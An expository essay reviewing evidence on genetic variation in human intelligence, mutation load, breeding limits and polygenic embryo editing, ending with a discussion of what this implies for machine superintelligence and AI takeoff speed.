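Genome-wide association studies (GWAS) have found nearly 4,000 places in the genome where common variants have small effects on cognitive ability or schooling (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023, *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*). Mutation-selection balance cannot explain why each of these variants is common. A given letter of DNA mutates about once in 100 million copies, so this balance would hold a harmful version at 30% only if it reduced reproductive success by about one part in 30 million. Random changes in the variant's frequency would overwhelm selection that weak.

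Across many human traits, genetic variants with larger effects tend to be rarer. The review *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation* concludes that this pattern rules out models in which a trait is unrelated to survival or reproduction. The pattern fits both mutation-selection balance and stabilizing selection, but it fits less well with trade-offs that keep large-effect variants common.

However, selection may have acted on something else that the same variants affect. In *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits*, Simons, Bullaughey and colleagues (2018) therefore model stabilizing selection on many traits at once. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* reports recent findings that the genetics of many human traits are consistent with stabilizing selection.

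The direction of the effects is more informative. In the 2025 debate about gene editing, a supporter plotted the variants from large GWAS of schooling and IQ. The rarer version of a variant raised the score about as often as it lowered it, even among variants carried on fewer than 1% of chromosomes. If harmful mutations accounted for most of these variants, the rarer versions should have lowered the score more often than they raised it. The plot favours stabilizing selection or chance as the explanation for common variants. We can't learn much from it about variants too rare for a GWAS to include.

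### Rare damaging variants

To find rarer variants, researchers have to read DNA letter by letter. Chen and colleagues did this for the protein-coding genes of 454,787 British volunteers and looked at variants found on fewer than 1 in 100,000 chromosomes. People with more variants that cut a protein short scored lower on a reasoning test, reacted more slowly and had less schooling, as did people with more variants that alter a protein. Variants that leave the protein unchanged had no such effect on either test, as expected if protein damage was the cause. But they were associated with slightly more schooling, so the schooling results may still contain some confounding.

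Eight genes individually passed a strict statistical test, and damage to any of them was associated with lower performance. The 79 people with a shortened version of the gene *KDM5B* scored 0.55 SD lower on reasoning, or about 8 IQ points. For *RC3H2*, the gap was 1.13 SD, or 17 points, but only 16 people carried such a variant. These figures are probably somewhat too high, since a strict cut-off favours genes whose effects happened to look large in the sample.

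Even harmful variants this large account for very little of the variation between people, because so few people carry them. *Population genetics and GWAS* gives the formula:

share of variance = 2 × p × (1 − p) × a²

Here p is the variant's frequency and a is its effect in SDs. Damage to *KDM5B* accounts for about 0.015% of the variance in reasoning scores. A common variant with a frequency of 30% and an effect of 0.02 SD, or 0.3 IQ points, accounts for about 0.017%.

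Six of the eight genes also affected other traits. People with damage to *KDM5B*, for example, had a weaker grip and less dense bones. Selection may therefore keep such mutations rare because of their other effects, even if intelligence itself made no difference to how many children people had. Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, found a similar overlap with mental illness. Among 76,783 people without schizophrenia, those with rare damaging variants in important genes had lower general cognitive ability, and variants that shorten proteins had a stronger effect in genes already linked to schizophrenia through rare variants.

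An earlier study, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, found no association between rare variants and cognitive ability. It counted variants with frequencies of up to 1%. Many of those probably do little harm, so including them may have hidden the effect of the damaging ones.

Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the total contribution of rare variants to 34 traits and diseases in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, using the whole genomes of 347,630 people. On average, the variants they measured accounted for 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and variants with a frequency below 1% contributing 20. About four-fifths of the rare variants' contribution came from outside the protein-coding genes, in regions that studies like Chen's do not examine.

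These are averages over many traits, so the split for intelligence could be different. Wainschtein and colleagues also left out variants with a frequency below 0.01%, including all the damaging variants that Chen and colleagues studied. The omitted variants probably don't add much, though. *Is missing heritability actually missing?*, a blog post on population genetics, calculates that rare variants contribute substantially only when selection against each is stronger than about one part in 1,000. Estimated selection is typically far weaker for brain-related traits.

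On this evidence, different variants seem to persist for different reasons. Mutation-selection balance explains the rare damaging ones well. Weak stabilizing selection and chance explain most of the common ones, and recent selection has changed how common some of these are.

### Children of related parents

Inbreeding can reveal mutations that do harm only when a person inherits two damaged copies of a gene. If two damaged copies are fatal and a fraction p of all copies are damaged, selection removes p² of all copies each generation. Mutation damages new copies at a rate u, so at equilibrium p is the square root of u. If u is 1 in 100,000, about 1 person in 160 carries a damaged copy, but only 1 child in 100,000 has two. The children of first cousins inherit identical copies from a shared ancestor across about one-sixteenth of their genome, so their risk of having two damaged copies is about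 1 in 5,000, or 20 times as high.

Deaths among the children of first cousins show that such mutations are widespread. *The existence of species rests on a metastable equilibrium* cites a combined analysis of 23 studies in which these children's death rate between the sixth month of pregnancy and the age of ten was about 4 percentage points higher than other children's. This implies that each person carries hidden mutations equivalent to 1.4 fatal ones.

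The effect of inbreeding on intelligence is a useful test of the explanations. Inbreeding should lower average ability only if the hidden versions of genes mostly lower it, as mutation-selection balance predicts. Under stabilizing selection alone, the hidden versions should raise ability about as often as they lower it, so the average should hardly change. Gerald Crabtree, a biologist at Stanford, reports in *Our Fragile Intellect* that between a quarter and a half of the children of very close relatives, such as siblings, have an intellectual disability. This fits the first prediction, but he relies on incidental reports, and doctors are more likely to report a family when a child is disabled. Severe disability is also a poor guide to why healthy people's scores differ.

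### Has mutation made people less intelligent?

Crabtree used the same evidence to argue in 2013 that human intelligence has been declining for thousands of years. He wagered that an average Athenian from 1000 BC would be among the brightest people alive today. His reasoning was:

1. Damage to any of about 215 of the 818 genes on the X chromosome can cause intellectual or emotional disability. If other chromosomes are similar, the brain depends on 2,000 to 5,000 genes in all.
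2. Each gene suffers a harmful mutation about once in 100,000 generations, so between 1 in 50 and 1 in 20 children have a new one in at least one of these genes.
3. Over 3,000 years, or 120 generations, everyone has very likely accumulated two or more.
4. Life in farming societies and cities demands less of each person, so selection no longer removes these mutations as it did among hunter-gatherers.

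If selection had stopped altogether, people would have gained 2.4 to 6 mutations in 120 generations at these rates. If each mutation lowered IQ by 8 points, as damage to *KDM5B* does, the average would have fallen by 19 to 48 points.

But the third step counts the mutations that arise, not those that selection removes. Popular Science's *Are People Getting Dumber?* quotes this objection from Kevin Mitchell, who also published a reply, *Genetic entropy and the human intellect* (2013). If a mutation lasts about 100 generations, then at Crabtree's rates people in a stable population would carry two to five of them, and the Athenian would have carried as many as people do today.

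Kalinka, Kelava and Lewitus (2013), in *Our robust intellect*, dispute the other steps. The X chromosome has unusually many genes that are active in the brain, so extrapolating from it gives too high a total. Many of the genes also do essential work elsewhere, such as helping cells divide, so selection would continue to act on them whatever people did for a living. Crabtree had argued that mobile pieces of DNA can knock out the one good copy of a gene in some brain cells, making intelligence less heritable and harder for selection to maintain. In a simple model, Kalinka and colleagues found instead that when a mutation would normally stay hidden, losing the good copy exposes carriers to selection, which then removes the mutation more effectively.

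Crabtree's own account of history is also hard to reconcile with his claim. He writes that people whose ancestors lived in cities have nearly the same abilities as people whose ancestors remained hunter-gatherers. If city life had relaxed selection enough to matter, the two groups should differ.

In 2016 Lynch argued more carefully that new mutations could lower human fitness in future generations. A newborn has about 100 new mutations. If 1% of them are harmful and each reduces fitness by 1%, they lower average fitness by about 1% per generation when nothing removes them. Lynch thinks medicine is removing much of the selection against mild mutations, and that the brain may be especially vulnerable because it depends on so many genes. As a check, he cites an experiment on mice with a very high mutation rate, whose litters shrank by 3.35% per generation. Adjusted for the human mutation rate,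 the decline would be about 0.5% per generation.

The 1% is a decline in fitness, though, and nobody knows how many IQ points that represents. The estimate also assumes that selection has stopped completely. Lynch calculates that if selection against a mutation instead fell to a tenth of its former strength, the mutation would take about 700 generations, or 17,500 years, to get halfway to its new frequency. Maxwell adds that the mice had more mutations but were not under weaker selection, and that a mutation no longer reduces fitness if medicine prevents its effects. This is a good objection to predictions about survival and reproduction, but it is weaker for intelligence, since a mutation can lower someone's ability without affecting how many children they have.

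Evidence that selection has weakened is also mixed. *Relaxed selection and mutation accumulation are best studied empirically* describes a study that compared four populations, using the father's age as an indirect measure of new mutations because older fathers pass on more. The disadvantage of having an older father was no smaller in twentieth-century Sweden than in earlier populations. Fewer infants died, but selection later in life seems to have made up for the weaker selection in infancy.

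Some people also worry that mutations will build up because fathers are getting older. Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, simulated a population of 20,000 in which each newborn had about two harmful mutations. Raising the mutation rate by 10% reduced the time the population took to increase its fitness by 10% from 151 generations to 127, because helpful mutations also became more frequent. This is better evidence against the worry about older fathers than against the worry about medicine, because the simulation didn't weaken selection.

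There is no good evidence that mutation has lowered human intelligence since ancient times. A slow decline in rich countries remains possible, but it would be very hard to detect over a few generations.

### What the explanations imply for higher intelligence

Under mutation-selection balance, repairing an embryo's damaged genes should produce a more capable and probably healthier person, even if average intelligence had not changed for 200,000 years.

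If stabilizing selection explains the differences, combining more of the variants that raise intelligence would still raise it, but the drawbacks that higher intelligence had in the past might still matter. If trade-offs explain them, there might be similar drawbacks, and a gain in one environment may be a loss in another. If the cause is directional selection that hasn't finished, combining the variants would produce gains that evolution was already making slowly.

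Since differences persist under all four explanations, their existence does not prove that intelligence was still rising when people began to farm.

In the debate about gene editing, supporters held that most of the available gains would come from common variants and only a minority from removing mutation load. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a group of rare harmful variants accounts for 1% of the variance in intelligence and each lowers it by 0.1 SD. Removing them all would raise the average by 0.01 / 0.1, or 0.1 SD. Suppose common variants also account for 1% of the variance, each with a frequency of 50% and an effect of 0.02 SD. Giving everyone two copies of the better version of each would raise the average by 1 SD, ten times as much, if the effects add up. If the rare variants also had effects of 0.02 SD, removing them would add 0.5 SD, half as much as the common variants. Common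 variants also probably account for more of the variance.

But this calculation leaves out harmful mutations that everyone carries. In the simulation by Matheson and colleagues, 56,255 slightly harmful mutations spread through the whole population in 200,000 generations, along with 6,387 helpful ones. Comparing living people cannot reveal the harmful ones, because nobody has the undamaged version. Some common variants may also be mildly harmful mutations that became common by chance, so mutation load cannot be cleanly separated from common variation.

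The supporters' claim also concerns the total gain and doesn't address which gains are safest. Repairing a broken gene is unlikely to have a hidden drawback, but a common variant that raises test scores may have stayed at an intermediate frequency because it also does some harm. If many common variants are like this, repairing mutations would account for a larger share of the gains worth having.

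## How much room is left above present human intelligence

In the 2025 debate about gene editing, a supporter claimed that a person would gain well over a thousand IQ points by carrying the better version of every variant in the human gene pool that affects intelligence. The figure comes from a short calculation, and nobody has measured it.

### The thousand-point arithmetic

Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, both versions of each are equally common, and the effects simply add up. Everyone inherits two copies of each, 20,000 in all, and the average person has the better version in 10,000 of them. With a heritability of 0.5, genes account for half the variance in IQ (15² = 225), or 112.5, so the genetic SD is 10.6 points. If each better copy adds *a* points, then

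10,000 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × a² = 112.5

and *a* is 0.15. A person with all 20,000 better copies has 10,000 more than average, and 10,000 × 0.15 is 1,500 points.

Nobody comes near this total because inheritance shuffles the versions at random. The number of better copies has an SD of only about 71, so even the person with the most out of 8 billion would have only about 450 more than average. Living people therefore all fall within a narrow band in the middle of the possible range.

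The total also grows with the number of variants, even though each must then have a smaller effect to produce the same differences between people.

| Variants | Points per copy | Best possible genome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | +150 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | +474 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | +1,500 |

The physicist Stephen Hsu made an early version of the argument in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). He calculated that 10,000 variants would leave room for about 100 SD, and concluded that people could be as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond everyone else. For simplicity, Hsu ignored how common each version of a variant is, which greatly affects the result. In the paper's own example, the average person carries 1,000 variants that lower ability, and having 100 fewer adds 3 SD. Removing all 1,000 would then add 30 SD,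 or 450 IQ points.

Hsu's evidence for the figure of 10,000 variants was weak. He compared the DNA of several thousand people and estimated that a difference of one SD in ability went with about 40 extra genetic differences, but the random error was 50 to 100. The order of magnitude is still plausible, because later studies have found hundreds of places in the genome associated with intelligence, and geneticists think thousands of variants affect it.

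### Why the total is not a forecast

The same arithmetic gives absurd results for height. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, report that a score built from about 12,000 height variants has an SD of about 4 cm. If both versions of each variant were equally common and had equal effects, a person with every tall version would be 6 metres taller than average, and a person with every short version would be 6 metres shorter, which would make their height negative. The effects must therefore stop being additive at some point in both directions. The same must be true for intelligence, since the calculation also implies an IQ of minus 1,400.

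The thousand-point total can't show whether intelligence is at an evolutionary equilibrium, though the supporter took it as a sign that selection had not exhausted the variants that raise intelligence. Any trait affected by thousands of variants has a large total, even one that stabilizing selection has held in place for a million years.

An IQ of 1,600 has no meaning, because IQ is a rank and a score of 195 already corresponds to about one person in 8 billion. The supporters of gene editing themselves thought that tests given to larger samples might work up to 150 or 170. Above that, a claim about ability has to describe what people can do, and nobody has a scale for that.

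Choosing a genome only for intelligence would also change every other trait that the same variants affect. Visscher and colleagues say it is the norm in genetics for a variant to affect several traits. They warn that an embryo edited for a very large change in one trait might not survive, and that it is very hard to predict how new combinations of variants would affect development before birth.

### Whether the effects keep adding up

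Within the normal range, adding up the effects of genetic variants works well. Hsu notes that relatives resemble each other roughly in proportion to the DNA they share. In the data he cites, IQ scores correlate at 0.77 for identical twins raised apart and at almost exactly half that, 0.38, for siblings raised apart, although the samples were only 87 and 144 pairs. Dairy farmers have also used additive predictions successfully for years.

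Hsu gives two reasons to expect this. First, sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes every generation, so natural selection works mainly on variants that help regardless of which others accompany them. Second, when the variants that matter are rare, hardly anyone carries two that interact. If two independently inherited variants are each on 10% of chromosomes, only 1% of chromosomes have both.

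The second reason becomes a problem for a heavily edited genome. Interactions stay hidden because the combinations of variants that would reveal them are rare, and editing would create those combinations deliberately. A critic in the 2025 debate illustrated this with two simple models. In one, each variant adds 1 point to an IQ of 100, and in the other, each variant multiplies IQ by 1.01. With 5 variants, the models predict IQs of 105 and 105.1, a difference no study could detect. With 500, they predict 600 and about 14,500.

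The combined effect of many variants could also be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The same critic imagined 100 variants that each raise the level of one chemical messenger in the brain. The average person has 7 of them, nobody has more than 15, and 15 is ideal. Each variant would then look helpful in every study, but a person with all 100 would have far too much of the messenger.

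A slight curve is enough to change the forecast. Suppose simple addition predicts a gain of *x* SD, but the real gain in points is

15x − 0.25x²

At 2 SD, the real gain is 29 points instead of 30. Researchers could easily miss this one-point difference, especially because test designers adjust the scale so that scores form a bell curve. Yet ability would peak at 225 points above average and then fall. If the curvature were four times as strong, the gain at 2 SD would be 26 points and ability would peak at only 56 points above average.

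There is a little evidence about height from the far end of the range. A supporter of gene editing pointed to a study of a professional basketball player who was about 7 standard deviations taller than average and whose additive genetic effects also made him an extreme outlier. But he is only one person, and he was chosen because he was healthy as well as very tall.

### What breeders have achieved

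Animal and plant breeders have moved traits much further than this. In 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for high or low oil or protein in its kernels, typically keeping about one ear in five. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reports that after 61 generations the high-oil and low-oil plants differed by 34 times the original SD, and the high-protein and low-protein plants by 19 times. By generation 100, oil in the high line had increased from under 5% of the kernel to about 22%, a rise of roughly 43 SD, and was still increasing, while the low-oil line had stopped near zero.

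Chickens changed almost as much. Hill's *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals* describes a trial in which researchers raised a 2001 strain of meat chickens alongside a strain that had not been selectively bred since 1957. On the same modern feed, males of the 2001 strain weighed 2.9 kg at six weeks, and males of the older strain weighed 0.64 kg. If the SD of weight in the older strain was about 10% of its average, the gap is about 35 SD. The supporters of gene editing put the total change since the wild junglefowl at about 40 SD.

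However, some of this came from mutations that arose during selection. By generation 70 of the maize experiment, inbreeding should have removed more than 80% of the original genetic variation, yet genetic variation did not fall measurably over the next 30 generations. Hill concludes that new mutations increasingly drove the response. In support, he describes an experiment that began with mice so inbred that they had almost no genetic variation, in which 50 generations of selection produced heavy and light lines that differed by about 20% of average weight. Dudley puts more weight on helpful variants that were rare at first, and on gene interactions that release new variation as selection proceeds. *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens* found evidence of both old and new variants, including a mutation with a large effect that appeared after about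 40 generations.

Gene interactions did not stop the breeders, but breeders have an advantage over anyone who edits a genome in one step. They choose from living animals in every generation, so they automatically favour gene variants that work well with those already selected. Someone making 500 edits at once would rely on effects estimated in ordinary people.

Large changes from artificial selection often did harm. US dairy cows doubled their milk yield in almost 50 years, about half of it through genetic change, while their fertility fell by about 1% a year, according to estimates. In an experiment on fruit flies, selection increased the number of bristles for 80 generations, but the number dropped sharply when selection stopped, because some of the variants behind the increase reduced fitness. In the high-oil maize, starch fell from 44% to 34% of the kernel between generations 65 and 100.

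Breeders could sometimes undo the damage. Leg problems in meat chickens worsened until breeders began selecting against them. By 2005, 75% of birds in three modern lines had good legs, compared with 68% in the unselected lines they came from. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection* describes how an animal can fuel faster growth either by taking in more energy or by using less for maintenance and activity. Where food is plentiful, eating more can fuel that growth without taking energy from the rest of the body.

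Intelligence may differ from oil content and weight because natural selection may have been improving human thinking for millions of years, while it never favoured making chickens as heavy as possible. One participant in the debate said that breeding faster cheetahs would be a more convincing test than breeding bigger chickens. Racehorses come close to that test, and the result is discouraging. Winning times in the Kentucky Derby have hardly changed since about 1950, although one analysis put the heritability of racing performance at almost 50%. Greyhounds show the same pattern. Hill says he doesn't know why, but his favourite explanation is that new mutations all make horses slower.

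Selective breeding has kept improving other traits that natural selection already favoured. Trotting horses became about 5% faster in 20 years, and the litter size of laboratory mice rose from 10 to 20 over 122 generations of selection. So a long history of natural selection does not always leave a trait near its limit. Breeding can move traits far outside their natural range, but these results don't show that it would move intelligence by 40 standard deviations.

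### What gene editing might add

The article that started the 2025 debate estimated that choosing the best of 500 embryos would raise IQ by about 12 points, while 500 edits to one embryo would raise it by about 50. It said that with genetic data and IQ scores from a million people, 300 edits could give someone greater genetic potential for genius than anyone has ever had.

Critics found mistakes in the article. One calculated that it had overcorrected for the unreliability of a short intelligence test and had not removed indirect effects, such as those of parents' genes on a child's upbringing. Together these errors inflated the gain by about 50%. The supporters replied that better predictors existed and would roughly cancel the errors out. After three changes to the calculation, they later estimated a gain of about 85 points for 500 edits, or 0.17 points per edit, which is close to the 0.15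 points per copy in the simple model. With that gain, a child who would otherwise have had an IQ of 100 would have an IQ of 185, a level reached by about 60 of the 8 billion people alive.

The more basic objection is that researchers mostly don't know which variants cause the differences. Because people inherit DNA in long stretches, most associated variants merely sit near one that affects the brain, and changing them does nothing. The supporters allowed for this with a statistical method that estimates how likely each variant in a stretch is to be the cause. But that method only helps to find which variant is behind an association, and the association itself may come from ancestry or upbringing.

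Estimates of small effects also tend to be too high, because researchers pick variants that happened to look helpful in their sample. This matters more for 500 edits worth a fraction of a point each than for a few large ones. The critic who compared adding with multiplying later admitted misunderstanding part of the supporters' method, but still thought it did too little to correct this bias. The critic guessed that two-thirds of the effects are not causal and that even the larger ones among the rest are exaggerated by 20–50%. Those figures would reduce the 85 points to between 19 and 24, or fewer if the small effects are more exaggerated.

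### How well scores predict differences between siblings

Comparing siblings is a good way to check part of this dispute. If a polygenic score predicts which of two siblings does better on a test, ancestry and upbringing are unlikely to explain the result.

In 2026, researchers at a company that sells a score for cognitive ability tested it on 4,642 pairs of British siblings. The score's correlation with a short reasoning test was 0.41 among people in general and 0.36 within families, or 88% as large. In 736 pairs of American children, the correlation within families was 96% as large as the general one, although with so few pairs the true share could be well below that. After correcting for the unreliability of the tests, the researchers estimated that the score's correlation with general ability within families was about 0.45, so the score accounts for about 20% of the variance.

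The company withheld the details of how it calculates the score, so nobody outside it can check the central result. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper for this reason. The researchers also tested a score made from public data and said their conclusions held for it too. But they acknowledged that another recent study found a larger drop within families.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev is much more pessimistic. In *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, he reports that a genetic score trained on intelligence tests explained only 2.9% of the variance in IQ, and one trained on the schooling of 3 million people explained about 6%. Even a perfect score made from common variants would be limited, because a study he cites estimated that their direct effects explain 14% of the variance, or 24% with indirect effects included.

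The company's result is hard to reconcile with the 14% limit. Its within-family correlation of 0.36, before any correction for unreliable tests, means that the score explains nearly 13% of the variance. If common variants can directly explain only 14%, the score already captures about nine-tenths of that, which is unlikely for a trait influenced by thousands of variants with tiny effects. Either the limit is too low or the new score is less accurate than it appears. Still, scores have clearly improved since Gusev wrote, and the sibling results are evidence against the guess that most of the associations come from ancestry or upbringing.

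The results don't identify which variants to edit. Because siblings inherit DNA in long stretches, a score can predict their differences well even if it consists entirely of variants that have no effect themselves but are inherited alongside ones that do. Gusev reports that one score explained 2.6% of the variance in IQ in a British sample but only 0.5–0.6% among people from Poland, China and Nigeria. A variant that affects the brain should usually do so in any population, but the variants inherited alongside it differ between populations. That could explain part of the drop, as could differences in upbringing. The evidence therefore supports choosing between embryos much better than it supports editing them, but the gains from choosing are small.

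Within families, people with higher scores also had slightly better self-reported health and were slightly less prone to anxiety and low mood. This is evidence against a serious drawback to higher scores in the normal range, but it doesn't rule one out for combinations of variants that nobody has ever had.

### Editing against disease

A model by Visscher and colleagues predicted that ten genetic edits would cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2% and that of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. Five edits would lower LDL cholesterol by about 5 SD. For major depression, the risk would fall only from 15% to 9%.

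The predicted gain from editing a variant in an average person is

2 × (1 − p) × a

Here *p* is how common the better version is and *a* is the effect of one copy. The gain is largest when a strongly protective version is rare, as for cholesterol and heart disease, because almost everybody then has two copies of the worse one. Common variants for intelligence have small effects. If each copy of the better version adds 0.02 SD and half of all chromosomes already carry it, ten edits add 0.2 SD, or 3 IQ points. Intelligence is therefore more like depression than cholesterol, and large gains would need hundreds of correct edits.

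Visscher and colleagues first assumed that every edited variant was a cause, then tested what happens if some are not. For a measured trait such as blood pressure or intelligence, the gain shrinks in proportion to the share of edited variants that are not causes. For disease it can shrink faster. Missing the two most important variants for coronary artery disease cut the predicted reduction in risk from 32-fold to 9.5-fold. They expect that editing tens or hundreds of variants could be technically possible in about 30 years, but consider its safety and usefulness highly uncertain.

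*Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply in the same issue of *Nature*, accepted that such reductions are possible in theory but argued that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Kevin Mitchell, whose book the sceptic in the debate relied on, was one of its three authors. The objection is even stronger for intelligence, because changing it would take more edits than these diseases would, and its causes are less certain.

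### How high intelligence could go

**People far more intelligent than today's average are possible, because some already exist.** Someone with an IQ of 145 usually owes part of it to upbringing and luck, so their genome would usually produce a lower average under ordinary conditions. In the simple model, a genome that would produce an average of 145 is 4.2 genetic SD above average, and about 1 person in 90,000 has one, or nearly 90,000 people alive today. This conclusion doesn't depend on how genes behave outside the known range. It would also hold if human intelligence were at an evolutionary equilibrium, although these people's genes might then have disadvantages that mattered more when food was scarce.

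**People above the highest known ability are probably possible.** In the model, the best genome among 8 billion people would be about 67 points above average. An average of 195, roughly the top score anyone alive could have, would need a genome 95 points above average, about 40% further out. It would be surprising if the limit of human ability were exactly at the best combination of genes in the current population. The maize and chicken results also suggest that traits can go further. But racehorses are a reason for caution, and nobody knows how soon the effects would stop adding up or begin to harm health. The supporters' 85 points would exceed the best living genome in the model, whereas the critic's 19 to 24 points would stay well within the known range.

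**No genetic evidence suggests that intelligence could rise without limit.** The 1,500 points are a ceiling, because a person can carry at most two copies of each favorable genetic variant. New mutations could raise that ceiling, but in laboratory animals they add only about 0.1 percentage points of heritability per generation. Brain cells also have physical limits, and long before reaching them a brain might need more energy than its body could supply. The real human maximum is probably higher than anyone has reached and far below 1,500 points above average. Present data cannot narrow that range much further.

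## What the argument supports about machine intelligence

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote about human evolution because they wanted to know what to expect from machines. Writers draw three conclusions about machines from the minimum-intelligence argument and the reasoning around it:

1. Intelligence far above the human level is possible.
2. Near the human level, small changes in the design of a mind can have large effects.
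3. Machines will pass through the range of human ability quickly.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

### Room above the human level

Humans could be close to the minimum intelligence needed for civilization and still be far from the maximum possible. In another passage reproduced on organism.earth, Bostrom sees no reason to suppose that humans have reached the highest ability possible even for a biological system.

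This modest claim holds up, but it doesn't show how much higher intelligence could go in a creature like us, since the limit could lie just above the threshold for civilization. That limit would not apply to machines. Suppose human intelligence stopped rising 200,000 years ago because a better brain needed too much food, too long a childhood and too wide a birth canal. A computer isn't born, its size isn't limited by a skull, and it takes its power from the grid. The brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as 5 million brains.

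Machines can also be faster than brains. Brain cells fire between 2 and 200 times a second, and their signals travel at 1 to 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky calculates that the laws of physics would allow thought at least a million times as fast as ours. A mind that fast would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. The calculation shows that the human brain is far slower than physics allows, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a fast mind.

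Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, also point out that much of natural selection went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Animals that die young have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Engineers can reward intelligence alone. They can also build designs that evolution almost never reaches because the intermediate versions are useless. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times.

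Machine intelligence has limits too, such as the supply of chips, power and training data. These limits don't depend on the width of the human pelvis, so we can't infer them from an equilibrium in human intelligence.

### From chimpanzee to human

The main evidence that small changes to a mind can have large effects is the comparison between chimpanzees and people. In an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Selection improved human brains for tasks like chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, and the same brains were later able to design nuclear reactors. He concludes that adding a little to a chimpanzee's mind can produce ability in a huge range of fields at once.

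Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, objects that brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans appeared, with no comparable gain in power. A supercomputer might therefore be no more a master of people than an elephant is of mice. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that more intelligence always brings much more power, but some small changes could still do so if they take a species over a threshold.

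Yudkowsky also argues from how brain size changed as brains became more efficient. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going elsewhere in the body. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Better designs must therefore have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

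The reasoning is sound for most of the last two million years, but it can't be extended to the recent past, because brains had probably stopped growing long before farming and have since shrunk by roughly one standard deviation. Yudkowsky accepts that the benefits of a larger brain may have levelled off recently, but adds that this need not have made people less intelligent. So the evidence that improvements made further improvements more valuable comes from brains below the present human level, while the question about machines is what happens at or above that level.

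### Christiano's objection

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks the jump from chimpanzee to human had a cause that need not recur. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that AI will more likely improve gradually, because somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first. ("Takeoff" in this debate means a rapid rise in what AI can do, rather than the start of farming.)

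*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his explanation for the jump, which is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, so simple and very valuable changes could go unmade for millions of years. Once those abilities began to matter for survival, they improved quickly. AI developers want useful machines from the start, so they will probably make such changes as soon as they can.

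As a toy example, suppose a species' level of technology is its reasoning ability multiplied by its ability to share knowledge. Evolution raises reasoning from 1 to 10 while sharing stays at 0.1, so technology rises only from 0.1 to 1. Then sharing starts to matter and rises to 10, which takes technology to 100. A developer who wanted technology from the start would have improved both abilities together, and technology would have passed through 4, 9, 25 and 49 on the way.

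Christiano says we should not be surprised if simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at technology. But he objects to the idea that machines would improve suddenly, because he expects developers to find similarly powerful changes early, while their machines are still weak in other ways.

Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it happened to produce humans, so some small change to an ape-like mind must make it capable in many fields at once. He argues that AI developers could stumble on something similar. He also thinks Christiano has not described the machines that are supposed to come first, which would have to be useful enough to transform the economy but unable to improve AI much further.

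Much depends on whether developers would overlook a simple improvement for long. They have done so before. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the example of neural networks, which the field dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also may not know what a neural network lacks, because they choose only the training method, which then sets the network's internal values. The essay gives only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change.

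*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. A commenter thought this estimate was far too low, since humans must have evolved through some changes of this kind. The objection seems right, unless the path to humans needed many mutations at once.

Christiano's objection is a good reason not to treat the chimpanzee's history as a forecast, but it isn't a reason to rule out a jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Even his slow takeoff is fast by ordinary standards. He defined it as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, while at 3% a year it takes 23 years.

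### What culture contributed

Another objection is that cumulative culture produced most of the difference between people and chimpanzees. If so, the fact that humans build spacecraft and chimpanzees don't is weak evidence of how much better an individual human brain is than a chimpanzee brain.

The last 12,000 years are strong evidence for this. People went from the first farms to landing on the Moon while inherited ability rose by little more than one standard deviation, even on the highest estimate from ancient DNA in West Eurasia. Most of that growth in power clearly came from something other than increases in inherited ability.

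A small change in the brain could still have set culture going. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through about

1 / (1 − p)

learners before someone gets it wrong. At 90% accuracy that is 10 learners, at 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites research by Lewis and Laland on this effect and suggests that culture may have become much more useful quite abruptly as people's other skills improved. On this account small changes did have large effects, but only because they made it possible to accumulate knowledge.

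Machines may not be able to repeat that gain. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, where a "sharp left turn" is a sudden rise in an AI system's abilities, that the human jump had a cause peculiar to evolution. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. People removed this obstacle when they began to pass on their learning. AI developers never faced it, because they can keep what a system has learned and train new systems on a vast amount of human writing.

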